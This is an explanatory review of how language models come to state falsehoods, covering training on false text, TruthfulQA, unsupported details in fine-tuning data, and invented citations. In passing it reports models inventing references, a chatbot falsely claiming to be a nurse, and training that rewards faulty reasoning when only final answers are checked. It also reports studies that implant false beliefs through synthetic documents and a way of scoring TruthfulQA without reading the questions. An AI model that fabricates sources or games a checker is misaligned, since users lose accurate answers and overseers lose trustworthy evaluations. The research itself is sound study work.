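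The effect was small, and among the smaller models it first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, in one test, the model learned even more from statements with a completely new tag. *Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar effect with two made-up news sources that described chatbots differently. After training, models gave the same answer as the source that had more often been right.

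Ordinary training text rarely offers such clear signals. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that developers usually mix documents from different sources without recording where each came from, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A model may therefore fail to distinguish a well-written false statement from a reliable one.

Even an explicit warning that a document is false may not stop a model from learning its claims. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of each of their false documents, explaining that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. Models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still implanted the beliefs, and the notice weakened only the most outlandish ones. Models can therefore follow a correction label in a prompt, as they did in Gracia's test of EU laws, even when a label in the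 training text doesn't reduce how much they learn from a falsehood.

### Popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA

Popular misconceptions are errors that many people repeat consistently, so the frequency arithmetic suggests that models should learn them. The best-known test of this is TruthfulQA (2021), which includes the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

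Lin and colleagues chose the questions adversarially. They discarded questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, then used what they had learned to write 380 more without first testing them on the model. This selection guaranteed that GPT-3 would do badly, and it may have favoured questions that confused GPT-3 for other reasons, such as unusual phrasing.

The study addresses this problem with matched control questions, which have the same form but ask about ordinary trivia or common sense. If the form had confused the models, they should have done badly on these questions too, but the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models did well. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to select the misconception questions, also got worse on them with size, as GPT-3 did. These checks make it likely that many of the false answers imitated human falsehoods.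 They are weaker evidence than an experiment that trains a model on corrected text, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the questions might exploit some weakness in the models related to meaning instead of form.

The best model in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could search the web. But the test counts "No comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt significantly affected GPT-3's truthfulness but not the share of its answers that were both true and informative. The better prompts seem mainly to have made it avoid more questions.

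Current models score much higher on TruthfulQA. An official 2025 version of the benchmark offers one true and one false answer to each question. The accompanying post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reports that the highest scores now often come from the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reverses the trend of 2021. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as approaching the human baseline on this version.

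These scores probably overstate the improvement, because a model can often identify the true answer from its wording. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. For the two-choice version, Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier that separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy using only six features of their wording, such as length and the number of negations. Negations helped most, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen. A small language model trained on the answers alone reached 83%. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

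### What later training changes

Post-training probably explains at least part of the improvement. Lin and colleagues added results for several newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. The newer models scored higher than the original ones but still far below the human baseline. Developers have since changed their models' size and training text as well as their post-training, so we can't tell from current chatbots' higher scores how much each change contributed.

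In the experiments with capital cities, further training on text that did not mention the affected countries failed to remove the false capitals. In one of the Qwen studies, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries worked much better. In one experiment, the models then favoured the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons.

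The same corrected models still did badly when Tian and Rizoiu used their yes-or-no answers to choose a capital. Only 10.8% of the choices were correct, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had received the same correction but had never seen the false statements scored 88.4%. The corrected models chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 cases, so they were no longer repeating the falsehood. In this experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the models had seen both together, which is closer to how most falsehoods appear on the web, 82.7% of the choices were correct after the correction.

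Developers can train a model on the right answer only if they know it has learned the wrong one. They can easily find lists of popular misconceptions, but they are unlikely to notice a wrong date in a local news story or an uncorrected figure in one language version of an EU law. Post-training has therefore probably reduced the errors TruthfulQA measures more than it has reduced obscure inherited errors.

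## Training on human-written texts that contain errors

After learning from general text, many models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train them on pairs of inputs and reference texts. The input may be a news article, a patient's notes or a mathematics problem, and the reference text is a summary or solution that a person wrote for it. The loss has the same form as before. For an input $x$ and a reference text $y$, it is $-\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)$, so training rewards the model for matching every word of the reference, whether or not $x$ supports it.

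A few unusual references can greatly affect this loss. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that a model incurs an infinite loss if it assigns zero probability to even one reference, however well it predicts the others. The model therefore has to assign some probability to every kind of detail found in references, including details that are not in the input.

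### How a true detail can teach a model to invent

Suppose a news article describes a council's plan to repair Harwick Bridge, and a journalist who knows the town summarises it as "Council to repair 1931 bridge". The year is correct, but the article doesn't mention it. A model trained on this pair can learn that summaries of articles about bridges give a year, but not how to find the year in the article. When it summarises an article about another bridge, it may add a guessed year.

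Suppose 30% of the reference summaries about bridges add a year, always correctly. A model that learns this pattern will add a year to 30% of its own summaries. If it has learned the right year for one bridge in ten and gives a wrong year for the rest, 27% of its summaries will contain a false year, although none of the references did.

The references caused these errors, and leaving out the years would have prevented them, but the errors are not inherited, because the model isn't repeating a falsehood from its training text. The 27% would be about the same if the journalists had got every year wrong, because it depends on whether the input supports the detail, not on whether the detail is true. Researchers in this area often call any unsupported detail a hallucination, even a true one, so their figures are not rates of false statements.

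### News summaries

The best-known measurement uses XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. The journalists wrote these summaries to introduce their articles, so they often contain facts that the rest of the article does not. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators read 500 of the articles and mark words the article did not support, both in the journalists' summaries and in those of four models trained on XSum. All three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the models' summaries.

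The annotators then used Wikipedia and web searches to check whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. For the best model, they unanimously judged only about one in ten to be true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the information the models added was wrong. That figure is probably too high, because a summary on which the annotators disagreed did not count as true.

They presumed the references were true and did not check them. If the references were true, the journalists added true facts and the models learned to add mostly false ones, as in the bridge example. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and its reference summary added the year of the election, 2016. One model trained on XSum also added 2016, but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Another called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". *Hallucinated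 but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classifies each name in a summary by whether the article supports it and, separately, by whether it is true.

The similar rates suggest that the models copied the habit, but the study did not include a model trained on fully supported summaries for comparison. Some of the errors probably had another cause, because between 16.9% and 19.9% of the models' summaries misrepresented information that was in the article, compared with 7.4% of the reference summaries.

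### Conversations and tables

In the dialogue dataset Wizard of Wikipedia, one person asks about a topic and another replies using a passage from Wikipedia. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues had two linguists judge 200 human replies from this dataset and 200 from each of two similar ones. They then trained three models on each dataset and had the linguists judge 200 replies from each model.

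| Dataset | Human texts with unsupported content | Model texts with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 76.9% | 73.1–79.3% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 36.0–81.2% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 67.0–81.5% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 65.2–79.0% |

GPT-2 had the highest rate on all three dialogue datasets, 15 to 19 percentage points above the human replies, so it amplified the fault. The frequency arithmetic for false statements may explain part of the increase. Most human replies add something, so a model that leans towards the most common kind of reply will do so more often than people did. Dziri and colleagues suggest other causes, such as early mistakes in a reply leading to later ones.

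The 36.0% figure is for CTRL, a version of GPT-2 designed to stay close to the passage. It reached that figure partly by copying large chunks of the passage whether or not they fitted the conversation. The linguists classed 42% of its replies as supported but uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human replies.

In each dataset, more than half of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences rather than factual mistakes. "I love to surf" may be true when a person writes it but is false when a chatbot does. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) quotes a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia that told a user it was a nurse.

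Reference texts for describing tables have similar problems. WikiBio contains 728,321 biographical tables, which its makers automatically paired with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia article, according to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) found that 62% of the sentences they checked contained information that was not in the table. For example, one sentence correctly named the drummer Michael Dahlquist's band, but his table gave only his occupation and instrument. The 62% is approximate because the annotators often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from a table.

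For another dataset, E2E, crowd workers wrote restaurant descriptions from lists of attributes such as price, food and area. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) used a program to compare the descriptions with the lists. In the training set, the errors (attributes the workers left out, added or changed) came to 17.7% of the listed attributes. A basic version of a system called TGen, trained on these descriptions, had an error rate of 15.9%, so it reproduced the fault without amplifying it. Nearly all of its errors were omissions rather than false statements.

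### Correcting the pairs

Dušek and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing for XSum, keeping the human descriptions and changing the attribute lists to match them. If a worker had written "city centre" for a restaurant listed as "riverside", the corrected list said "city centre". When they trained the basic version of TGen on the corrected pairs, its error rate on the original test fell from 15.9% to 1.0%.

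About 94% of this system's errors therefore depended on mismatches in its training data. But the same correction lowered the error rate of a second system, SC-LSTM, only from 31.5% to 29.4%. So the share of errors that came from these mismatches differed greatly between the two systems, even though their training data was identical.

The correction did little harm to TGen's output. Descriptions from some versions overlapped slightly less with the human ones afterwards, which Dušek and colleagues interpret as a small loss of fluency. But when they checked 100 descriptions from one of these versions by hand, they found only 5 slightly awkward ones, compared with 14 before the correction.

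### Removing or ignoring faulty examples

Most references are harder to correct than a list of restaurant attributes. The simplest alternative is to delete the faulty ones, but this can remove most of the data. If the XSum training set resembles the sample that annotators checked, deleting every reference with unsupported content would leave about 47,000 of its 204,045 examples. Deleting a reply from a conversation can also make the next reply incoherent.

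Kang and Hashimoto developed loss truncation, a method for automatically finding training examples that may contain errors. They first read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a set of news articles, and found that 35% added facts that weren't in the text the model had to summarise. One headline said that Microsoft would release some software on "Thursday", although the text gave no day. Headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, because a model can't predict a day that isn't in its input. Kang and Hashimoto therefore trained a model on all the data for a while and then skipped the examples with the highest loss.

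They skipped 60% of the examples in the main experiment. They also proved that if $c$ is the share of examples skipped, the squared distance between the resulting model and human text is at most $2c + c^2$ plus a term for how badly the model fits the remaining data. The distance can't exceed 1, and at $c = 0.6$, $2c + c^2$ is already 1.56, so the proof guarantees nothing at that setting and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

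Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Human headlines averaged 3.63, and headlines from the best ordinary method averaged 3.51. Loss truncation reached 3.79 when Kang and Hashimoto combined it with a rule that kept only the most probable tenth of the model's outputs. That combination produced much less varied headlines, with a diversity score of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for loss truncation alone and 0.98 for ordinary sampling. Loss truncation alone also improved overall quality.

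A high loss means that a text is surprising, but a surprising text can be true. The method may discard a correct but unusual name, and it will tend to keep a misconception that many references repeat, because the model soon learns to predict it. So the method should work better against scattered mistakes than against consistent ones.

### Rewriting references

Rewriting flawed examples keeps them in the training data but takes much more work than removing them. For the FaithDial dataset, crowd workers edited 84.7% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies they were shown (21,447 replies) so that the Wikipedia passage paired with each reply supported it. They also had to change 28.1% of the other speaker's lines to keep the conversations coherent. In a sample of 500 edited replies, 5.6% still contained unsupported content.

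Dziri and colleagues then trained T5 on either the original or the rewritten replies and had people judge 200 of its answers. The share with unsupported content was 55.8% with the original replies and 23.2% with the rewritten ones. Loss truncation on the original replies reduced it only to 42.5%. Rewriting cut unsupported answers by 58%, and most of those that remained probably came from the model, since the rewritten replies had so little unsupported content. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten dataset was only a third as large and also taught the model to admit when it did not know something.

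Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried rewriting on a much smaller scale in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Two medical students working in a hospital checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients against a section of the hospital notes and found 286 unsupported details. Only 15 contradicted the notes. The rest were usually not errors, because a doctor may know things that are recorded elsewhere or not at all.

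Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the unsupported or contradicted details in 100 doctor-written summaries, then trained Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned versions and tested it on 20 other patients. The model trained on the cleaned summaries produced 1.55 such details per summary, compared with 2.60 for the model trained on the originals. It left out about as many key facts but used more medical jargon (1.68 terms per summary instead of 1.05). Each student who looked for these details in the doctors' summaries spent 36 hours on the task, including resolving disagreements.

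GPT-4 was less affected. It received only five examples, in its prompt, and produced an average of 0.70 such details per summary with original examples (14 in total), 0.40 with cleaned ones (8) and 0.45 with no examples (9). These counts are so small that the differences could easily be due to chance.

### True facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even if every answer it is trained on is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the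 resulting models on other questions.

Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had lowered its accuracy little. After 50 passes it had learned them all and was less accurate. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the test fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning.

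Across all the runs, accuracy in percent roughly followed

$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Learning another tenth of the set as unknown facts thus lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect also appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are can increase errors about who founded a company.

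Gekhman and colleagues think that this training teaches a model to give answers that have no basis in what it had already learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), in its review of related work, describes another possible mechanism, in which the names in newly learned facts become more probable answers even in unrelated contexts.

These errors complicate any before-and-after comparison, because a model can make more mistakes after fine-tuning even if the new text is entirely correct. To count the mistakes as inherited, researchers also have to find the same falsehoods in that text, as Hosen did with the conversations about studying abroad.

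Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Removing the unknown facts does too, and it did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%, but its correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. All of these results come from a single model, although Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 also chose fine-tuning examples to match what their model already knew.

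### Readers who prefer the model's text

Human references are not always better than a model's descriptions. Dhingra and colleagues had crowd workers choose between pairs of descriptions for 1,100 WikiBio tables, and the best type of model scored higher than the human references. But the researchers had told the workers to penalise any information that was not in the table, even if it was true. The workers may therefore have preferred the model's descriptions for keeping to the table rather than for being more accurate.

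The hospital study is better evidence. The two medical students rated 20 summaries by doctors and 20 by GPT-4 without knowing which were which, and GPT-4 scored higher on all five qualities. The doctors' score for consistency with the notes was unfairly low because the students saw only part of the record, but that doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage in fluency or plain language. However, no patients rated the summaries.

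Imitating the doctors seems to have limited one model. LED, an older model trained on 20,942 of the doctors' summaries, received ratings similar to theirs. An automatic comparison with the doctors' summaries ranked LED first because it matched their wording more closely than GPT-4 did. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) notes the same problem with automatic comparison on XSum, where a model can lose points for leaving out an unsupported detail that the reference summary contains.

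### Flawed solutions that train a model better

For mathematics and programming, correct human solutions can be worse training material than a model's incorrect ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on human solutions and on two sets of solutions by Gemma 2 27B, one with correct final answers and one with wrong ones. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% with the model-written solutions that had correct answers and 40% with those that had wrong answers.

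The gap was smaller on MATH, a harder test, where the same model reached 17%, 23% and 19% respectively. The difference between 17% and 19% is about ten of the 500 test problems, and Chandra and colleagues report the highest accuracy during each training run, which makes small differences less reliable. The base model already reached 17% with four worked examples in its prompt, so training on the human solutions did not improve on that.

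A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain mostly sound steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten such solutions by Gemma and found only minor problems in six. They also think the model-written solutions are easier to learn from because they resemble what the smaller model would write. To test this, they had Gemma 2 27B reword the human solutions without changing the content. Training on the reworded solutions instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for the 2B model and from 30% to 37% for a 9B version. Both sets of solutions were correct, so the improvement came from the wording.

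Correctness still mattered when the solutions came from the same source. On Countdown, a number puzzle with no human solutions, Gemma 2 2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions to the MATH problems, with made-up formulas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the correct answer.

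| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model did about as well when a quarter of the solutions were flawed as it had with the human-written solutions. When all the solutions were flawed, it did worse than the untrained base model, which scored 12% without examples.

These results don't carry over directly to factual errors. A model can learn a useful method from a solution that contains one arithmetic error, because the other steps are still valid. A sentence with a wrong date has no valid steps from which the model could work out the correct date.

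### Checkable rewards

Developers can also train a model without human solutions, using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known model trained with this method. The model can't learn errors from human solutions during this stage, though it may have learned them earlier.

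A program that checks only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. Chandra and colleagues found fundamental flaws in four of ten Gemma solutions that reached the correct answer. One solution, which counted the ways to choose four courses from a list, counted some combinations twice but still reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can often check the result. A program can't work out a person's birthday or a drug's side effects in the same way, so it has to compare the model's answer with an answer key or a reference work. If that source is wrong, training will reward the model for repeating the mistake, even though the model was never given a human-written answer to imitate.

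## Telling human errors from machine errors in published text and cited answers

Papers and web pages published since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, contain mistakes by language models as well as by people. A model can learn both kinds, so a falsehood in its training text no longer shows that a person made the mistake. The two are easiest to tell apart in references, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and researchers can look up millions of references automatically.

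### References that nobody can find

A citation that matches no known work does not show that a model invented it. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (aarontay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from works dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Someone may have merged two real papers, since the supposed authors published on related subjects around that time. The evidence is not conclusive, because the citing works come from poor-quality sources whose dates could be wrong.

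Google Scholar probably helped the reference spread. When it can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference, with a title and a citation count but usually no link to a text. An author who sees the entry may assume the paper exists and copy the details, as authors often do with references to real papers.

*GhostCite* includes cases with more reliable dates. A paper from a 2022 security conference cites work called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but those proceedings contain no such paper. Another reference, which appears in 16 papers, gives the wrong title for a real paper about a method called AugMix. The researchers traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, so software other than a language model spread this error.

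Many unmatched citations are not errors. *GhostCite* checked 2,530 references by hand and found that 1,301 existed, another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 (29%) were wrong or untraceable. A missing database record can mislead even when a model certainly wrote the reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references without letting them search, and classed 11.4% to 56.8% as invented, depending on the model. When another model searched the web for 75 of the references classed as invented, it judged 8 to be real.

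The type of mistake doesn't reliably show whether a person or a machine made it either. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that a paper in a dental journal cited a 2021 preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac as an article in Nature, with an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors said that the error came from a language model's suggestion, although it looks like an ordinary citation error.

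### Comparing error rates before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can still estimate how many unmatched citations come from models by comparing the current rate with the rate before people used models to write. If the earlier rate is $r_0$ and the current rate is $r_1$, the share attributable to the change is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

Human mistakes and database gaps that occur at the same rate in both periods cancel out in the subtraction. The method gives the share of references invented by a model across a whole collection of papers, but it can't identify which references those are.

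*LLM hallucinations in the wild* checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. It searched two large databases for each title, discarded entries that were not academic works, and looked for the rest in Google Scholar. The share of references with no match was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, it exceeded the earlier level by 0.21 percentage points in bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central, 0.39 in arXiv and 1.91 in SSRN.

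The researchers attribute this excess to language models. They estimate it at 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued. PubMed Central contributed 64% of the estimated total for August, and the researchers had examined only a 10% sample of its recent papers. Across arXiv subfields, the excess tended to be larger where abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation.

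Their count excludes real titles with invented authors. It also excludes many invented works that other papers have already cited, because the researchers accepted a title if Google Scholar showed consistent citations to it. They might well have accepted the non-existent paper with 43 citations as real.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit as a letter to The Lancet in 2026. As CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains, they took references with an identifier and compared the cited title with the title registered under that identifier. If the titles did not match, and the cited one was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, they counted the reference as fabricated. They found 4,046 among 97.1 million references. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9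 in the first seven weeks of 2026, which gives

$$\frac{56.9 - 4}{56.9} = 0.93$$

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had fabricated references in 2023. If the 2023 rates had continued, early 2026 would have had about 93% fewer fabricated references and 90% fewer affected papers.

False alarms make little difference to this result. The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not fabricated. If these false alarms were spread evenly over the papers, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Removing them from both rates would leave the difference unchanged and raise the share from 93% to about 95%.

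### What else could have changed

The 93% includes the effect of everything that changed after 2023. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues said they could not determine the cause, but paper mills or deliberate misconduct might have contributed. Paper mills are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers from 2025 that contained a total of 15 fabricated references.

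Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that this often reflects honest mistakes by authors who did not check a model's output. But the 11 suspicious papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, so a low count doesn't rule out a paper mill. A mill can also use language models, and the references they fabricate are then machine errors as well as products of fraud.

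Other causes would need to have had a large effect to overturn the result. If they had doubled the ordinary rate from 4 to 8 per 10,000 papers, language models would account for 86% of the fabricated references, and if they had tripled it to 12, the share would be 79%. The share would fall below half only if the ordinary rate had risen above 28, about seven times its 2023 level.

Gaps in database coverage could exaggerate the increase, because new papers cite recent works that the databases may not have indexed yet. The stable rates before 2023 in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* don't rule this out, since databases have had years to index the works those older papers cite. But an indexing delay would not readily explain why papers with more signs of machine writing have more unmatched references.

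Using 2023 as the baseline could have the opposite effect and make the 93% figure too low. ChatGPT was already available, so authors may have used it for some of that year's papers, and it may have invented some of the references counted. The effect is probably small, since journals take months to publish a paper and The Decoder reports that the rate was flat throughout 2023.

The two audits differ far more on the rate of invented references than on the trend. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025 is about 0.013% of references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates 0.27% for PubMed Central, about twenty times higher. The gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues left out references without a usable identifier, about 23% of the total. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so many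 of the invented references were probably in that group.

### Why other audits give different shares

*GhostCite* found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from leading AI and security conferences in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024. The increase makes up 45% of the 2025 rate. That share would be 39% if the increase were measured from the highest yearly rate in 2020–2024, and 53% if it were measured from the lowest.

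This is about half the share in the biomedical audit, but the increase was larger, at 0.72 percentage points of papers compared with 0.33. The share is lower because the baseline rate was higher. One reason is that *GhostCite* counts real works with badly wrong titles as well as untraceable works. The baseline also includes 2023 and 2024, when some authors already used models. If new checking tools have reduced people's own mistakes, the baseline is too high for 2025. If the rate without models were 0.6% of papers, the share would be 63%.

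Naddaf and Quill mention another analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, which found that the share with a potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. The share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands with such references has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026). A sevenfold increase gives an attributable share of 1 − 1/7, or about 86%.

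| Papers with at least one such reference | Earlier rate | Later rate | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.035% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) | 90% |
| Three computer-science conferences | 0.3% (2024) | 2.6% (2025) | 88% |
| AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) | 45% |

A strict definition of error can push the share attributed to machines towards 100%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed 30 as fabricated, all in the most recent papers. One of the fabricated references had the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong. People seldom make that kind of mistake by accident, so a count restricted to such cases will find few in earlier years, even if people were making many other mistakes.

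Naddaf and Quill's own analysis, for Nature, covers only publications from 2025, so it has no earlier year for comparison. The company Grounded AI ran its citation checker on more than 4,000 of these publications and ranked them by how likely they were to contain machine-made errors. Nature's journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that apparently does not exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear. If 65 in 4,000 were typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 would contain such a reference.

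That figure may be too low, since the checker found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. The ranking favoured mistakes that models typically make, which Grounded AI had identified from 20,000 machine-written papers. People make some of the same mistakes, so the figure is not an estimate of how many publications contain machine errors. To apply the formula, Nature would have to run the same procedure on publications from before ChatGPT.

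### How often a cited source supports the claim

Citations of non-existent works account for only a small part of the errors in published papers. Much more often, the cited work exists but does not support the claim. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of quotation errors in medical papers at 16.9%. Similar measurements now exist for models that search the web and include links in their answers.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with links. A program paired each sentence with its cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's claims and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's, and the other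 nine models fell in between.

Between 23% and 61% of these models' citations therefore failed, compared with 16.9% for medical authors. Part of the gap comes from how failure was defined and scored. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The judge also scored each link separately, so both links in a sentence could fail even if the two pages together supported it. A link at the end of a passage counted as a citation for the preceding sentences that had no link, whether or not it was intended to cover them. The medical studies mostly relied on specialists, who could class a small discrepancy as a minor error.

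The amount of searching also affects how well cited pages support a model's claims. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools. With a limit of two uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's, close to the human rate of about 83%. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were relevant. They think the models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages.

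As with human quotation errors, an unsupported claim may still be true and a supported one may be false.

### Errors from pages a model reads while answering

An error that a model copies from a page during a search is not inherited from its training text, even if a person made the original mistake. To trace the error, a researcher has to know what the model read.

Sometimes the cited page is false and the model reports it accurately. This may be how chatbots came to describe bixonimania, an invented eye condition, as real. Such an answer would pass a check of whether the source supports it, and the model would not avoid the error by reading the page better. The cause is much easier to test than it is for training text, because a researcher can give the model a corrected copy of the page and ask the question again without retraining it.

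In other cases the page is right and the model misreports it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for such mistakes in three "deep research" systems, in which several model-driven agents search, take notes and write a report. They sampled sentences from each agent and compared them with the material the agent had received. Agents that extracted or summarised text from one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the pages from a search at once made mistakes in 62.0%.

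The agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 31% of those were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of a statement that the agent had read. Hirsch and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences. When the researchers told the final agent to avoid uncited material and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by 5 percentage points.

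A search can also make an invented work look real. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the non-existent paper, it replied that the paper existed and linked to another journal's page that cited it. It had read that page correctly but treated the citation as proof that the paper existed. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it, but the result depended on how the question was worded.

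*GhostCite* suggests that this weakness is general. The researchers gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, and asked whether each was valid. The models averaged 38% correct, worse than guessing. However, the researchers requested web search through an outside service, and they warn that this may not have activated the models' full search tools.

Models with search also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy of the page. By this test, 3–13% of each system's links were invented, and 5–18% were dead in total. Every dead link from four OpenAI models with search was apparently invented,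 but about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system led to pages that had once existed.

Rao and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their checker. But some of the addresses they counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved. When they gave three models a tool for checking links, confirmed dead links fell below 1% of the total.

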